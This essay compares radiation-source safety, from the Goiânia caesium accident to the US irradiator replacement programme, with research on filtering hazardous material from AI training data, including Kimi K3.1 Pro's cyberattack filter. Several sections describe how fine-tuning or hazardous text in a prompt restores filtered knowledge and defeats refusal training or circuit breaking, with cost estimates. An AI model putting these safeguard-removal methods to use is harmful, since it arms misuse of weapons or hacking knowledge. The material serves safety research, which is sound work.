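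He sold the pieces to a scrap dealer, who noticed that night that the material glowed blue. The dealer invited neighbours and relatives to look at it and gave away fragments the size of rice grains. Some people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter, and a six-year-old girl handled it while eating.

Doctors diagnosed allergic reactions to food, then a tropical disease, but the dealer's wife became convinced that the powder was making people ill. On 28 September she and one of her husband's workers took the remains of the source by bus to the city's public health office. The next morning a visiting physicist borrowed a radiation meter designed for uranium prospecting. It went off the scale wherever he pointed it, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He reached the office in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

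The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found caesium on or inside 249 of them. Twenty-eight people had radiation burns. Four died: the girl, the dealer's wife and two of his workers. Cleaning up 93 grams of radioactive material required demolishing seven houses and produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste. According to IRPA's *Goiania's Legacy*, the waste has to stay isolated for 300 years. That is ten half-lives of caesium-137, after which about a thousandth of the radioactivity will remain.

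The chemical form of the source made the accident much worse. In 1983 a very similar accident with cobalt-60 in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, caused little contamination and no deaths. The IAEA thought the harm in Goiânia might have been as limited if the caesium had been less soluble and had not glowed. It recommended that regulators consider the physical and chemical properties of a source before licensing its manufacture. A less soluble material would have limited the damage even if everyone had behaved the same way.

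### What dose control takes for granted

Limiting dose by time, distance and shielding requires an institution that keeps custody of the source, and people nearby who want to be protected. Both were missing in Goiânia. The clinic had gone through the normal licensing process, and a named physicist and physician were responsible for the machine, but this didn't help once they stopped looking after it. The people who found the powder didn't know it was dangerous, and its glow attracted them.

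Theft is a different problem, because the danger may be what attracts the thief. The main fear is a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The IAEA suggested developing warning signs that the general public would recognise. Such signs might have saved the families in Goiânia, but they could also help a thief find the right machine.

Owners also have to keep caesium sources secure for decades. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, and the Goiânia source still had more than two-thirds of its 1971 strength when the two men found it. *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains why American owners keep sources they no longer use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not make them dispose of a source unless they are ending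 all licensed activities at a site, and disposing of caesium may require government help. The NRC does require extra security and national tracking for the two most dangerous categories of source. These measures make loss or theft less likely, but they still depend on every owner following the rules for decades.

The ALARA calculation for workers gives almost no reason to replace these machines. At the NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem, a removal costing $500,000 would have to prevent about 96 person-rem of exposure, and a few technicians behind a thick shield will never receive close to that much. A planner could include the risk of theft, but would then need to estimate its probability, which nobody can do with much confidence. An AI developer loses custody in the same way when it publishes a model's weights, because it can no longer control who uses the model or which safeguards they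 keep.

### Paying hospitals to switch

An X-ray irradiator produces radiation only while switched on and contains no radioactive material to steal. *US Report Proposes Replacement Of Caesium-137 In Medical Equipment* (Dalton, 2008) reported that Congress had asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study the risk of theft. The Academies recommended that the government promote replacements for caesium chloride.

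The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, began replacing caesium irradiators in 2014. Its Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project removes the old machine free of charge, which saves the owner at least $500,000, and pays up to half the price of an X-ray machine. In the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress set the goal of eliminating every caesium blood irradiator in the country by the end of 2027. The deadline applies to the NNSA, and hospitals can still refuse to take part.

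By 31 December 2025 the NNSA had eliminated 389 of 436 blood irradiators, according to the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. In *Office of Radiological Security*, Hirsch (2025), the director of the NNSA office in charge, had counted 373 in early July, so the NNSA eliminated another 16 in just under six months. At that pace the remaining 47 would be gone by about the middle of 2027. The last few could take longer, because in February 2026 NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) put the share removed or under contract at 94 per cent, which left about 26 machines whose owners had not signed up.

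Removals have continued since then. In July, NNSA (2026) announced that North Dakota had become the 14th state or territory with no high-risk quantities of caesium-137. Research irradiators are further behind, and the 2027 deadline does not cover them. Hirsch reported that 61 per cent had been removed or were under contract by July 2025.

France and Norway moved to X-ray machines earlier than the United States. Switzerland reported removing its caesium blood irradiators in 2024, and Britain has a programme modelled on the American one. In May 2026, NNSA removed the last one from Lebanon (NNSA, 2026). The National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021) returned to the subject in a wider survey of alternatives to radioactive sources. Summarising its findings, Ferguson (2023) described progress as uneven across uses and singled out the change from caesium to X-rays for blood and research as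 the most notable.

### The Seattle release

Removing a source can also go wrong. In May 2019 a contractor came to collect the Seattle irradiator from a University of Washington research building as part of the replacement project. The crew had plenty of distance and shielding, since they worked with remote manipulators and cameras and the source was inside a steel box with walls 30 centimetres thick.

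The plan was to take the sealed capsule out of its holder, but the holder would not unscrew. The crew then cut into the holder with a high-speed saw, at a point they thought was safe, and sliced into the capsule several times. The box could stop gamma rays but was not built to contain powder. Caesium escaped, contaminating 13 people and all seven floors of the building. Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose operator had hired the contractor, said the exposures posed no health risk.

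Only a small amount of the caesium escaped, but the release disrupted more than 80 research programmes. During the clean-up, officials expected the response, decontamination and rebuilding to cost $66 million to $72 million. NNSA's *Sealed Source Recovery at the University of Washington* (2020) called the accident preventable and a near miss for something much more serious. It concluded that the crew could have recovered the source without taking it out of its holder. NNSA no longer lets subcontractors do that kind of cutting or grinding on site.

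The accident is a reason to remove caesium sources more carefully, but a weak reason to leave them in place, because someone will eventually have to dispose of every source and waiting ten years reduces its radioactivity by only about a fifth.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank protective measures in what they call the hierarchy of controls, with the most reliable first. For a blood irradiator it looks like this:

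| Control | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop doing whatever creates the hazard | Not irradiating blood for patients who don't need it |
| Substitution | Do the same job with something less dangerous | An X-ray machine |
| Engineering | Put a physical barrier between people and the hazard | The lead shield |
| Procedure | Change how people work | Limits on time near an exposed source |
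| Protective equipment | Protect each person separately | Gloves and a respirator during a clean-up |

Shielding is an engineering control, and limiting time is a procedure. Distance is an engineering control when a remote manipulator keeps workers back, and a procedure when they follow a rule to stand back. All three rank below elimination and substitution in the hierarchy of controls. Protective equipment ranks last, and it is particularly weak against caesium. A lead apron half a millimetre thick, of the kind worn for medical X-rays, would stop only about 5 per cent of the gamma rays.

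Measures rank higher in this order when they depend less on people doing the right thing every day. A procedure fails when someone forgets it, and a shield fails when someone takes it apart. An X-ray machine abandoned in a derelict clinic would pose no radiation hazard. It does need a shield while it is running, so substitution hasn't made the lower controls unnecessary, but it has made their failure much less serious.

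The substitute also changes whether using caesium is justified in the ICRP's sense, because hospitals can now get the same benefits another way.

### The case for keeping caesium

Unlike a caesium source, an X-ray machine has a tube and a power supply that can fail. If a hospital has only one machine, a failure may leave it without irradiated blood for the patients who need it. Hospitals also have to pay for servicing and sometimes for changes to the building. The NNSA tells them to consider reliability, maintenance and infrastructure costs before switching, and it sometimes pays for warranties and spare parts.

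But caesium machines have running costs too, including security and background checks on staff. They also get slower, so a bag of blood that once needed five minutes needs more than six after ten years. The University of Connecticut expects to save millions of dollars by removing four irradiators, according to UConn Today's *Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer*.

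The NNSA says that X-ray machines work as well as caesium irradiators or better, but it is promoting the switch, so its claim alone is not enough evidence. Many hospitals have agreed to switch, which is better evidence, although the subsidy makes it hard to know how many would have done so at full price.

Removing all 436 blood irradiators at $500,000 each would cost the government about $218 million, roughly the cost of three Seattle clean-ups, plus its share of the new machines. The GAO puts the potential damage from a dirty bomb in the billions. If an attack would cost $5 billion, the removals would pay for themselves by reducing the chance of one by a little over 4 percentage points over the years the machines would otherwise have remained in use. Nobody knows whether they reduce it by that much, so the case for the programme rests partly on a judgement about how much to spend on preventing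 a rare disaster.

Removal moves the caesium, without destroying it, from hundreds of hospitals and universities to a few specialised sites. The material is easier to guard in a few places that exist for the purpose, but they must still guard it for centuries.

Some users of radioactive sources have no good substitute yet. Laboratories use caesium chloride to calibrate radiation instruments, and the National Academies' *Use of Radioactive Materials in Commercial Applications Has Increased by 30 Percent* reports that a 2021 study called for research on alternatives to begin immediately. Many large plants that sterilise medical products with cobalt-60 can't switch yet either. The Department of Energy is paying for better security at these plants while it tests electron beams as a replacement.

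## Removing hazardous material from pretraining data

AI developers can also deal with a hazard at its source by filtering documents about it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without documents about biological weapons would still lack knowledge of them after its developer published it. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

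They were most concerned about open-weight models, whose parameters (or weights, the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and change. Input classifiers give these models little protection because users can leave them out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help for long either, since a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each a small adjustment of the parameters after the model processes a batch of text) can usually undo it.

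### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter had two stages. To build the first, the team took 24,453 scientific documents that other researchers had collected as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They used a language model to list terms typical of these documents, such as "pathogen". A program then searched every document in the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two matches, about 92 per cent of the total, went straight into the training set.

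The rest could go to a second stage, a small classifier that the team had trained on about 198,000 examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. The team excluded documents that the classifier scored above a set threshold. The keyword search would flag a hygiene leaflet that mentioned pathogens twice, but the classifier could still clear it. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model, because a keyword search takes little computing and the classifier had to read only the flagged documents.

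The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. The first 500 billion tokens came from general web text, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more science and instruction data. For comparison, the team trained one model on all the data, with nothing filtered out.

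The strictest version of the filter used only the keyword search and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage and 9.36 per cent in the final one. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage only, and removed 4.96 per cent of the documents there. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered training data repeated a small part of the remaining text.

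*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts this strict filter's recall at 98 per cent and its precision at 44 per cent. The filter caught nearly all the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless.

### Ignorant, but able to read

The main test was a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, the filtered models scored about the same as the unfiltered model.

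The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them in two passes through the 24,453 documents. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of hazardous text. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

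But the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering had limited exposure only during training. Adding circuit breaking made the models less able to use the supplied information, but no combination of defences held when attackers fine-tuned the model before supplying the abstract.

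O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper for a model could also read it without the model's help. This is reassuring for a single paper, but less so for an agent that can find hundreds of papers, compare them and plan an experiment, because most of the help then comes from general ability, which the filter deliberately preserves.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for every kind of bad behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that filtering can keep out precise facts found in a few documents, but cannot prevent tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without any special knowledge.

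### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model scored 30.8 per cent on a test of hazardous knowledge, against 33.7 per cent for the unfiltered one. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the part of the score above chance fell by a third:

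(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The filtered model's scores in general knowledge, science, prose, code and mathematics did not fall significantly. The result is encouraging, but the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance on hazardous knowledge, so there was little to remove. Anthropic also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore that knowledge.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on its output. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on documents that an AI had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harmful content, did best. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model that had done almost as well. When they added Sonnet as a second check on the smaller model's work, filtering no longer reduced the trained model's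 hazardous knowledge, and its score on that measure rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages were too different from the AI-written examples.

### Filtering single tokens

Both teams removed whole documents, but hazardous knowledge is often scattered through documents about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how scattered such knowledge can be, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of web documents as medical, but more than three-quarters of all documents contained at least one medical token. Only about half the text in the flagged documents was medical.

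They therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens, and tried two ways of using the labels. In the milder method, the model saw medical words in context but wasn't trained to predict them. In the stricter method, they replaced those words with a blank marker. They kept biology in the training data to test whether a filter could separate it from medicine, since the two subjects overlap so much.

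At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would have needed only one seven-thousandth of the computing to match the model with the stricter token filter at predicting medical text. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model with the milder token filter gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

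Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40 per cent of the way through training rather than at the beginning, so a developer who filters only the last part of the training data gets much less protection.

A model trained on filtered data might not recognise a dangerous question and so might not refuse it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models with the stricter token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

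Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same for document filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve in every subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do from any text, whereas larger models improve by learning the details of each subject, which requires documents about that subject.

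Filtered models still improve at medicine as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered models, so the gap widens. Anyone who hopes to replace a capability limit with filtering should track the filtered model's own progress, because a large enough model might eventually reach a dangerous level. Rathi and Radford add that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

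### Virus proteins

Some of the models that could help most with designing a pathogen work with biological sequences rather than ordinary language. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and their usual safeguard has been to filter the training data. Evo 2, which works with DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

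*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this kind of filtering works. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained ESM-2 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed different sets of viral proteins from the training data, ranging from those of viruses that infect humans to those of all viruses and their close relatives.

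One test scored how well the models' predictions about mutations matched laboratory measurements, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect ranking. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for a model trained without any viral proteins. Filtering therefore slowed the growth of the unwanted ability but did not stop it. The filtered model made 36 per cent of the unfiltered model's gain, with a wide uncertainty range of 13 to 60 per cent. On other proteins, it made 99 per cent of the gain.

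The first layer of filtering gave most of the benefit, as with the lead blankets in a nuclear plant. Removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses took out 0.11 per cent of the data. Removing all viral proteins and their relatives took out 4.8 per cent, about 42 times as many entries, but the effect on the 650-million-parameter model's performance on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. But the wider filter barely harmed performance on other proteins, so a developer would have little reason to refuse it.

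The effect also varied widely between viruses, and most of the average came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On mutations in the influenza family, the largest filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one. ESM-2 models are fairly poor at viral proteins even without filtering, which limits how much ability a filter can remove.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored performance at every model size. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning on data that the filter allowed also restored part of the loss. When the largest filtered model was fine-tuned on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its viral mutation score rose 63 per cent of the way to the unfiltered model's original score.

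The safeguard on Evo 2 has a similar weakness. In a 2025 experiment cited by Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses). The experiment could not show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning had restored, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

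### Training against the material

While all these teams tried to keep hazardous material away from the model, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, deliberately used some of it. They too chose medicine as the unwanted subject, and began by removing the most medical documents, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. They then used the most strongly medical part of the removed text for gradient ascent. An ordinary training step adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts a text better. After every 50 of these, Glarou and Jaggi took one gradient ascent step, which adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction and made the model worse at predicting medical text.

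To measure the result, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained with data filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A model that had also been trained against medical text needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In the smallest models, the difference was threefold. Compared with filtering alone, the added training hardly changed performance on general text but made the model somewhat worse at biology questions.

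Controlled exposure therefore protected better than no exposure. This doesn't fit the analogy with radiation, where a dose never protects the worker who receives it. Vaccination is a somewhat better comparison. "As low as reasonably achievable" may also be the wrong aim for hazardous training data if a developer can use a small, carefully handled amount to make the model harder to misuse.

Not every kind of deliberate exposure works. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the model convincing but false information by adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, but the documents often raised its score on the hazardous questions, perhaps because they made it more familiar with the subject.

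DETER's advantage also depends on the test. On medical questions rather than medical papers, models with token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end of the longest attacks. Glarou and Jaggi did not try the two methods together. Their models were small, and medicine may be easier to suppress than a subject like programming, where useful and dangerous skills overlap more.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge in a removable part

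Filtering also removes knowledge that people could put to good use. An early forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, proposed leaving out material on cyberattacks and biological threats. A reader objected that a model with no knowledge of security would write insecure code. The author replied that programmers need to know about common bugs but not how to exploit them, and that anyone who did need exploitation techniques could train a specialised model.

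Missing a moderate amount of hazardous material now looks riskier than the author expected. The author also thought it would do little harm because models learned so little from each example. But larger models tend to learn more from each example, and experiments with poisoned data suggest that a small, fixed number of bad documents can be enough to affect a model of any size. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, although a stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier.

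Gradient routing is meant to solve both problems by storing what the model learns from hazardous material in a part that engineers can remove. Shilov and colleagues tested a version of it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They reserved a small share of the parameters in each layer, and articles labelled as biology could change only those parameters. For some of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parameters so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles, whose labels might be wrong, could change all the parameters. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

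The method works even when the labels are incomplete. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology article mostly changes them rather than the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent as much. If a data filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

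Removing the biology parameters was also about as hard to reverse as filtering. The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology to regain what it had lost, compared with 85 to 92 million for filtered models and 13 million for a model put through unlearning after training. The method took about 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues expect that their model, like a filtered one, could still use hazardous information in a prompt.

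Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, used as a stand-in for specialised code. A developer can switch on any combination of modules, so a virologist could use a version with the virology module but not the cybersecurity one. Roland and colleagues needed to train only one model to serve five kinds of user, whereas filtering the data would have required training five.

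They also repeated the test of incomplete labels, with half of the labels missing. With the modules off, their model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training. The figure for filtering was 85 per cent. Their method was clearly better, but it still left the model with considerable knowledge of the removed subjects.

A developer could delete the hazardous modules from a model before releasing its weights openly. The developer would still have to guard the complete version, much as a specialised site guards caesium that hospitals have given up. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Some subjects may also overlap too much for any method to separate them.

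### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Filtering consistently had more effect on larger models in these experiments, but the results conflict on whether lost capabilities are also harder to restore in larger models by fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford found that recovery gets easier with size, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it gets harder.

Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure it. Rathi and Radford give the cost of recovery as a share of the computing that went into pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues give the amount of computing itself, and convert it into dollars. Glarou and Jaggi count fine-tuning tokens. Each of their models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the computing for a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so their results can be converted into all three measures:

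| Cost of recovery | Filtering, 113 million parameters | Filtering, 1,030 million | DETER, 113 million | DETER, 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 130,000 | 100,000 | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |
| Computing (smallest filtered model = 1) | 1 | 7 | 3 | about 150 |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.006% | 0.0005% | 0.017% | 0.010% |

For filtering, the number of tokens fell slightly as the models grew, the amount of computing rose sevenfold, and the share of pretraining fell to about a twelfth. The same experiment could therefore support the claim that filtering gets stronger in larger models or the claim that it gets weaker. Even DETER, which looks much stronger in larger models by the first two measures, gets weaker by the third.

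The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference, because Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery also took a growing share of pretraining. They gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, about 315 billion tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Proteins may also behave differently from text.

The protein result is weaker at the larger model size than it first appears. Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs for the model with 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 for the one with 3 billion (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations). But the larger model uses 4.1 times as much computing for each token. Dividing by that gives 3.4 to 5.9, which covers the smaller model's entire range. The larger model may have needed no more data than the smaller one, in which case its recovery took more computing only because it uses more for each token.

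Roland and colleagues used a different test, fine-tuning every model on the same half a million tokens and measuring how much ability it regained. Larger models regained less. This fits the idea that recovery gets harder as models grow, but half a million tokens is a much smaller share of a large model's training, so the attack was relatively weaker on the larger models.

The teams also measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper. A model can improve at such prediction by picking up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which probably explains some of the difference between 300 million tokens in one experiment and 100,000 in the other.

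The absolute cost of an attack is the most useful figure for deciding whether to publish a model, because attackers must pay for computing and data whatever share of the original training that represents. The share is better for judging whether the safeguard keeps up as developers spend more on training.

### What the cost of recovery measures

Radiation protection measures dose in rem and puts a price on avoiding each one. The closest thing to a common unit in research on filtering is the cost of recovering the removed knowledge, which can be expressed in dollars. The amounts so far are small. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that repeating one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, enough for roughly 10 hours on one chip. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues needed 2,880 chip-hours to filter the data, using 80 chips for a day and a half.

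At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, DETER's twentyfold improvement only raises the computing cost of attacking the 1-billion-parameter model from about a fifth of a cent to about four cents. The same multiple could add much more to the cost of attacking a frontier model, but nobody has tested it at that size.

An attacker needs data as well as computing power. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not a lot, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run a few thousand more. They expect the data to be harder to get. The collection they used, along with its sister datasets and tests, cost its makers more than $200,000. O'Brien's team thinks a suitable set for fine-tuning could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help. Truly dangerous data might be even harder to assemble.

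How much a filter protects therefore depends on how scarce the filtered material is. Most protein sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding them. An attacker who can download everything the filter removed for free pays only for the computing. Filtering may protect quite well if the material is secret or exists only as the experience of a few specialists, though the training data would then contain less of it to remove.

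When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that the models needed examples from a family to become good at it. This is a reason to control the data as well as the model. Restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses could keep later models from gaining that ability, even if their developers don't filter their data. It would not help with data that people have already copied.

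A measurement of the work needed to recover filtered knowledge also gives only an upper limit, because someone may find an easier attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, the easiest attack was to paste the missing information into the prompt, which needed no fine-tuning. The measurement also doesn't show what harm people could do with the knowledge they recover. Maiwald and colleagues say that no test yet connects a protein model's scores to biological risk.

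### After the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, each attacker also no longer has to pay the cost of recovery. One capable person can fine-tune the model and post the result, and everyone else can download it. A safeguard that costs $80 or even $80,000 to undo would keep out people who lack the money or skill only until somebody did the work for them.

Developers also lose the chance to correct mistakes. If they discover that the filter missed an important set of documents, they can publish a better model but cannot withdraw the old one. They also cannot see who is fine-tuning it, or for what purpose. The owner of a lost caesium source may find it, and its radioactivity fades over decades, whereas copies of a model do not decay and fine-tuning them will probably get cheaper.

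Filtering can be more effective if the developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders can then fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that service, and the developer can check the data they submit. Filtering is weakest when a prompt contains hazardous documents, but an input classifier can look for them. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this weakness, because a company could give trusted scientists access to a database of hazardous research and let a filtered model read it for them, without giving everyone the same knowledge.

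Filtering may therefore be least durable in open-weight models, where it is most needed. It still makes misuse harder, especially for people who don't know how to fine-tune a model, and the filtered models in the experiments lost little general ability. But these models were all far from the frontier, unlike Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer removed cyberattack material from its training data and then published the weights.

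## Kimi K3.1 Pro: a frontier model trained without cyberattack material

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. To limit misuse of the open weights, Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from part of the training. For comparison, it also trained a version with that material left in. The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test and the comparison version solved 90.5 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3, the previous model, had solved 33.3 per cent.

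### A filter on the later stages of training

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Much of the added training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

As this training grew, the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of Moonshot's response. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general mid-training data and a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and the final training. Moonshot removed both the security material and the security tasks, and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

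K3.1 Pro was built from K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Rathi and Radford's filter worked far less well when they started it partway through pretraining, and Moonshot started filtering even later. A developer who filtered from the beginning might get a larger reduction.

Moonshot didn't want to eliminate the skill either. In *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, Antipov (2026) reports the company's argument that open models help organisations check their own code, including old systems that rarely get a security audit. The 81 per cent came from a moderate filter, and a harsher one would probably have hurt defenders more.

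### The hacking test

Moonshot's test, xdev-bench-hard, uses real flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run code of the attacker's choice, that works with the software's usual defences switched on. It proves success by retrieving a hidden string from a closed test environment. It has three attempts at each task and no strict time limit.

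Real attackers get no hint, as Antipov points out, so a score of 81 per cent doesn't mean that the model can break into eight programs out of ten. The hint also makes the test a poor measure of how the filter affected the model's knowledge, because it gave the model some of the specific information that it might otherwise have lacked, much as the abstracts in the prompt did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The filter might make more difference if the model had to find the flaws unaided.

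### Two tasks fewer

The simplest way to judge the filter is to compare the points it removed with the points the model would otherwise have gained over K3:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%

By this measure, the filter removed about a sixth of the gain. K3 was already available in July, so the whole gain took roughly three months. At a steady pace, a sixth of the gain is about two weeks of progress.

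The sum somewhat understates the filter's effect, because a model that solves nine-tenths of a test has little room left to improve. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The three attempts also hide some of the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the chance of failing a single attempt would be the cube root of the share left unsolved. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the middle row of this table is only an illustration:

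| | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro, released | K3.1 Pro, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved within three attempts | 33.3% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| Implied success on one attempt | 13% | 43% | 54% |
| Tasks solved, if the test has 21 | 7 | 17 | 19 |

On single attempts, the filter would have removed over a quarter of the gain.

The last row is inferred from the scores. All three correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 21, as does the 85.7 per cent (18 tasks) that Moonshot reports for V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The test therefore probably has 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21.

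The filter's entire measured effect is two tasks out of 21. Two equally capable models could easily differ by that much through luck, and even a gap of four tasks out of 42 would not be conclusive. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is far too large for luck to explain. The evidence that K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3 is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that the filter made it worse at hacking.

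### Facts and skills

One explanation for the small effect is that hacking depends mostly on general skill. Someone writing an exploit reads unfamiliar code, works out how the program will handle unexpected input, runs an experiment, studies the failure and tries again. A programmer hunting an ordinary bug does nearly all the same things. Moonshot kept the ordinary programming tasks, so the model still practised most of the skills an attacker needs.

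Knowledge of a particular pathogen is different because people usually learn from laboratory experiments how a given mutation changes a virus, and a model can't reliably work this out from general biology. If the few papers that report the result are missing from the training data, the model has little evidence from which to infer it.

Hacking is also much easier to practice than laboratory biology. A computer can check within moments whether an exploit works, so a model can improve by trial and error without reading anything about attacks. Practicing biology this way would require a laboratory. Filtering text doesn't affect what a model learns from its own attempts, so Moonshot had to remove reinforcement learning tasks as well as documents.

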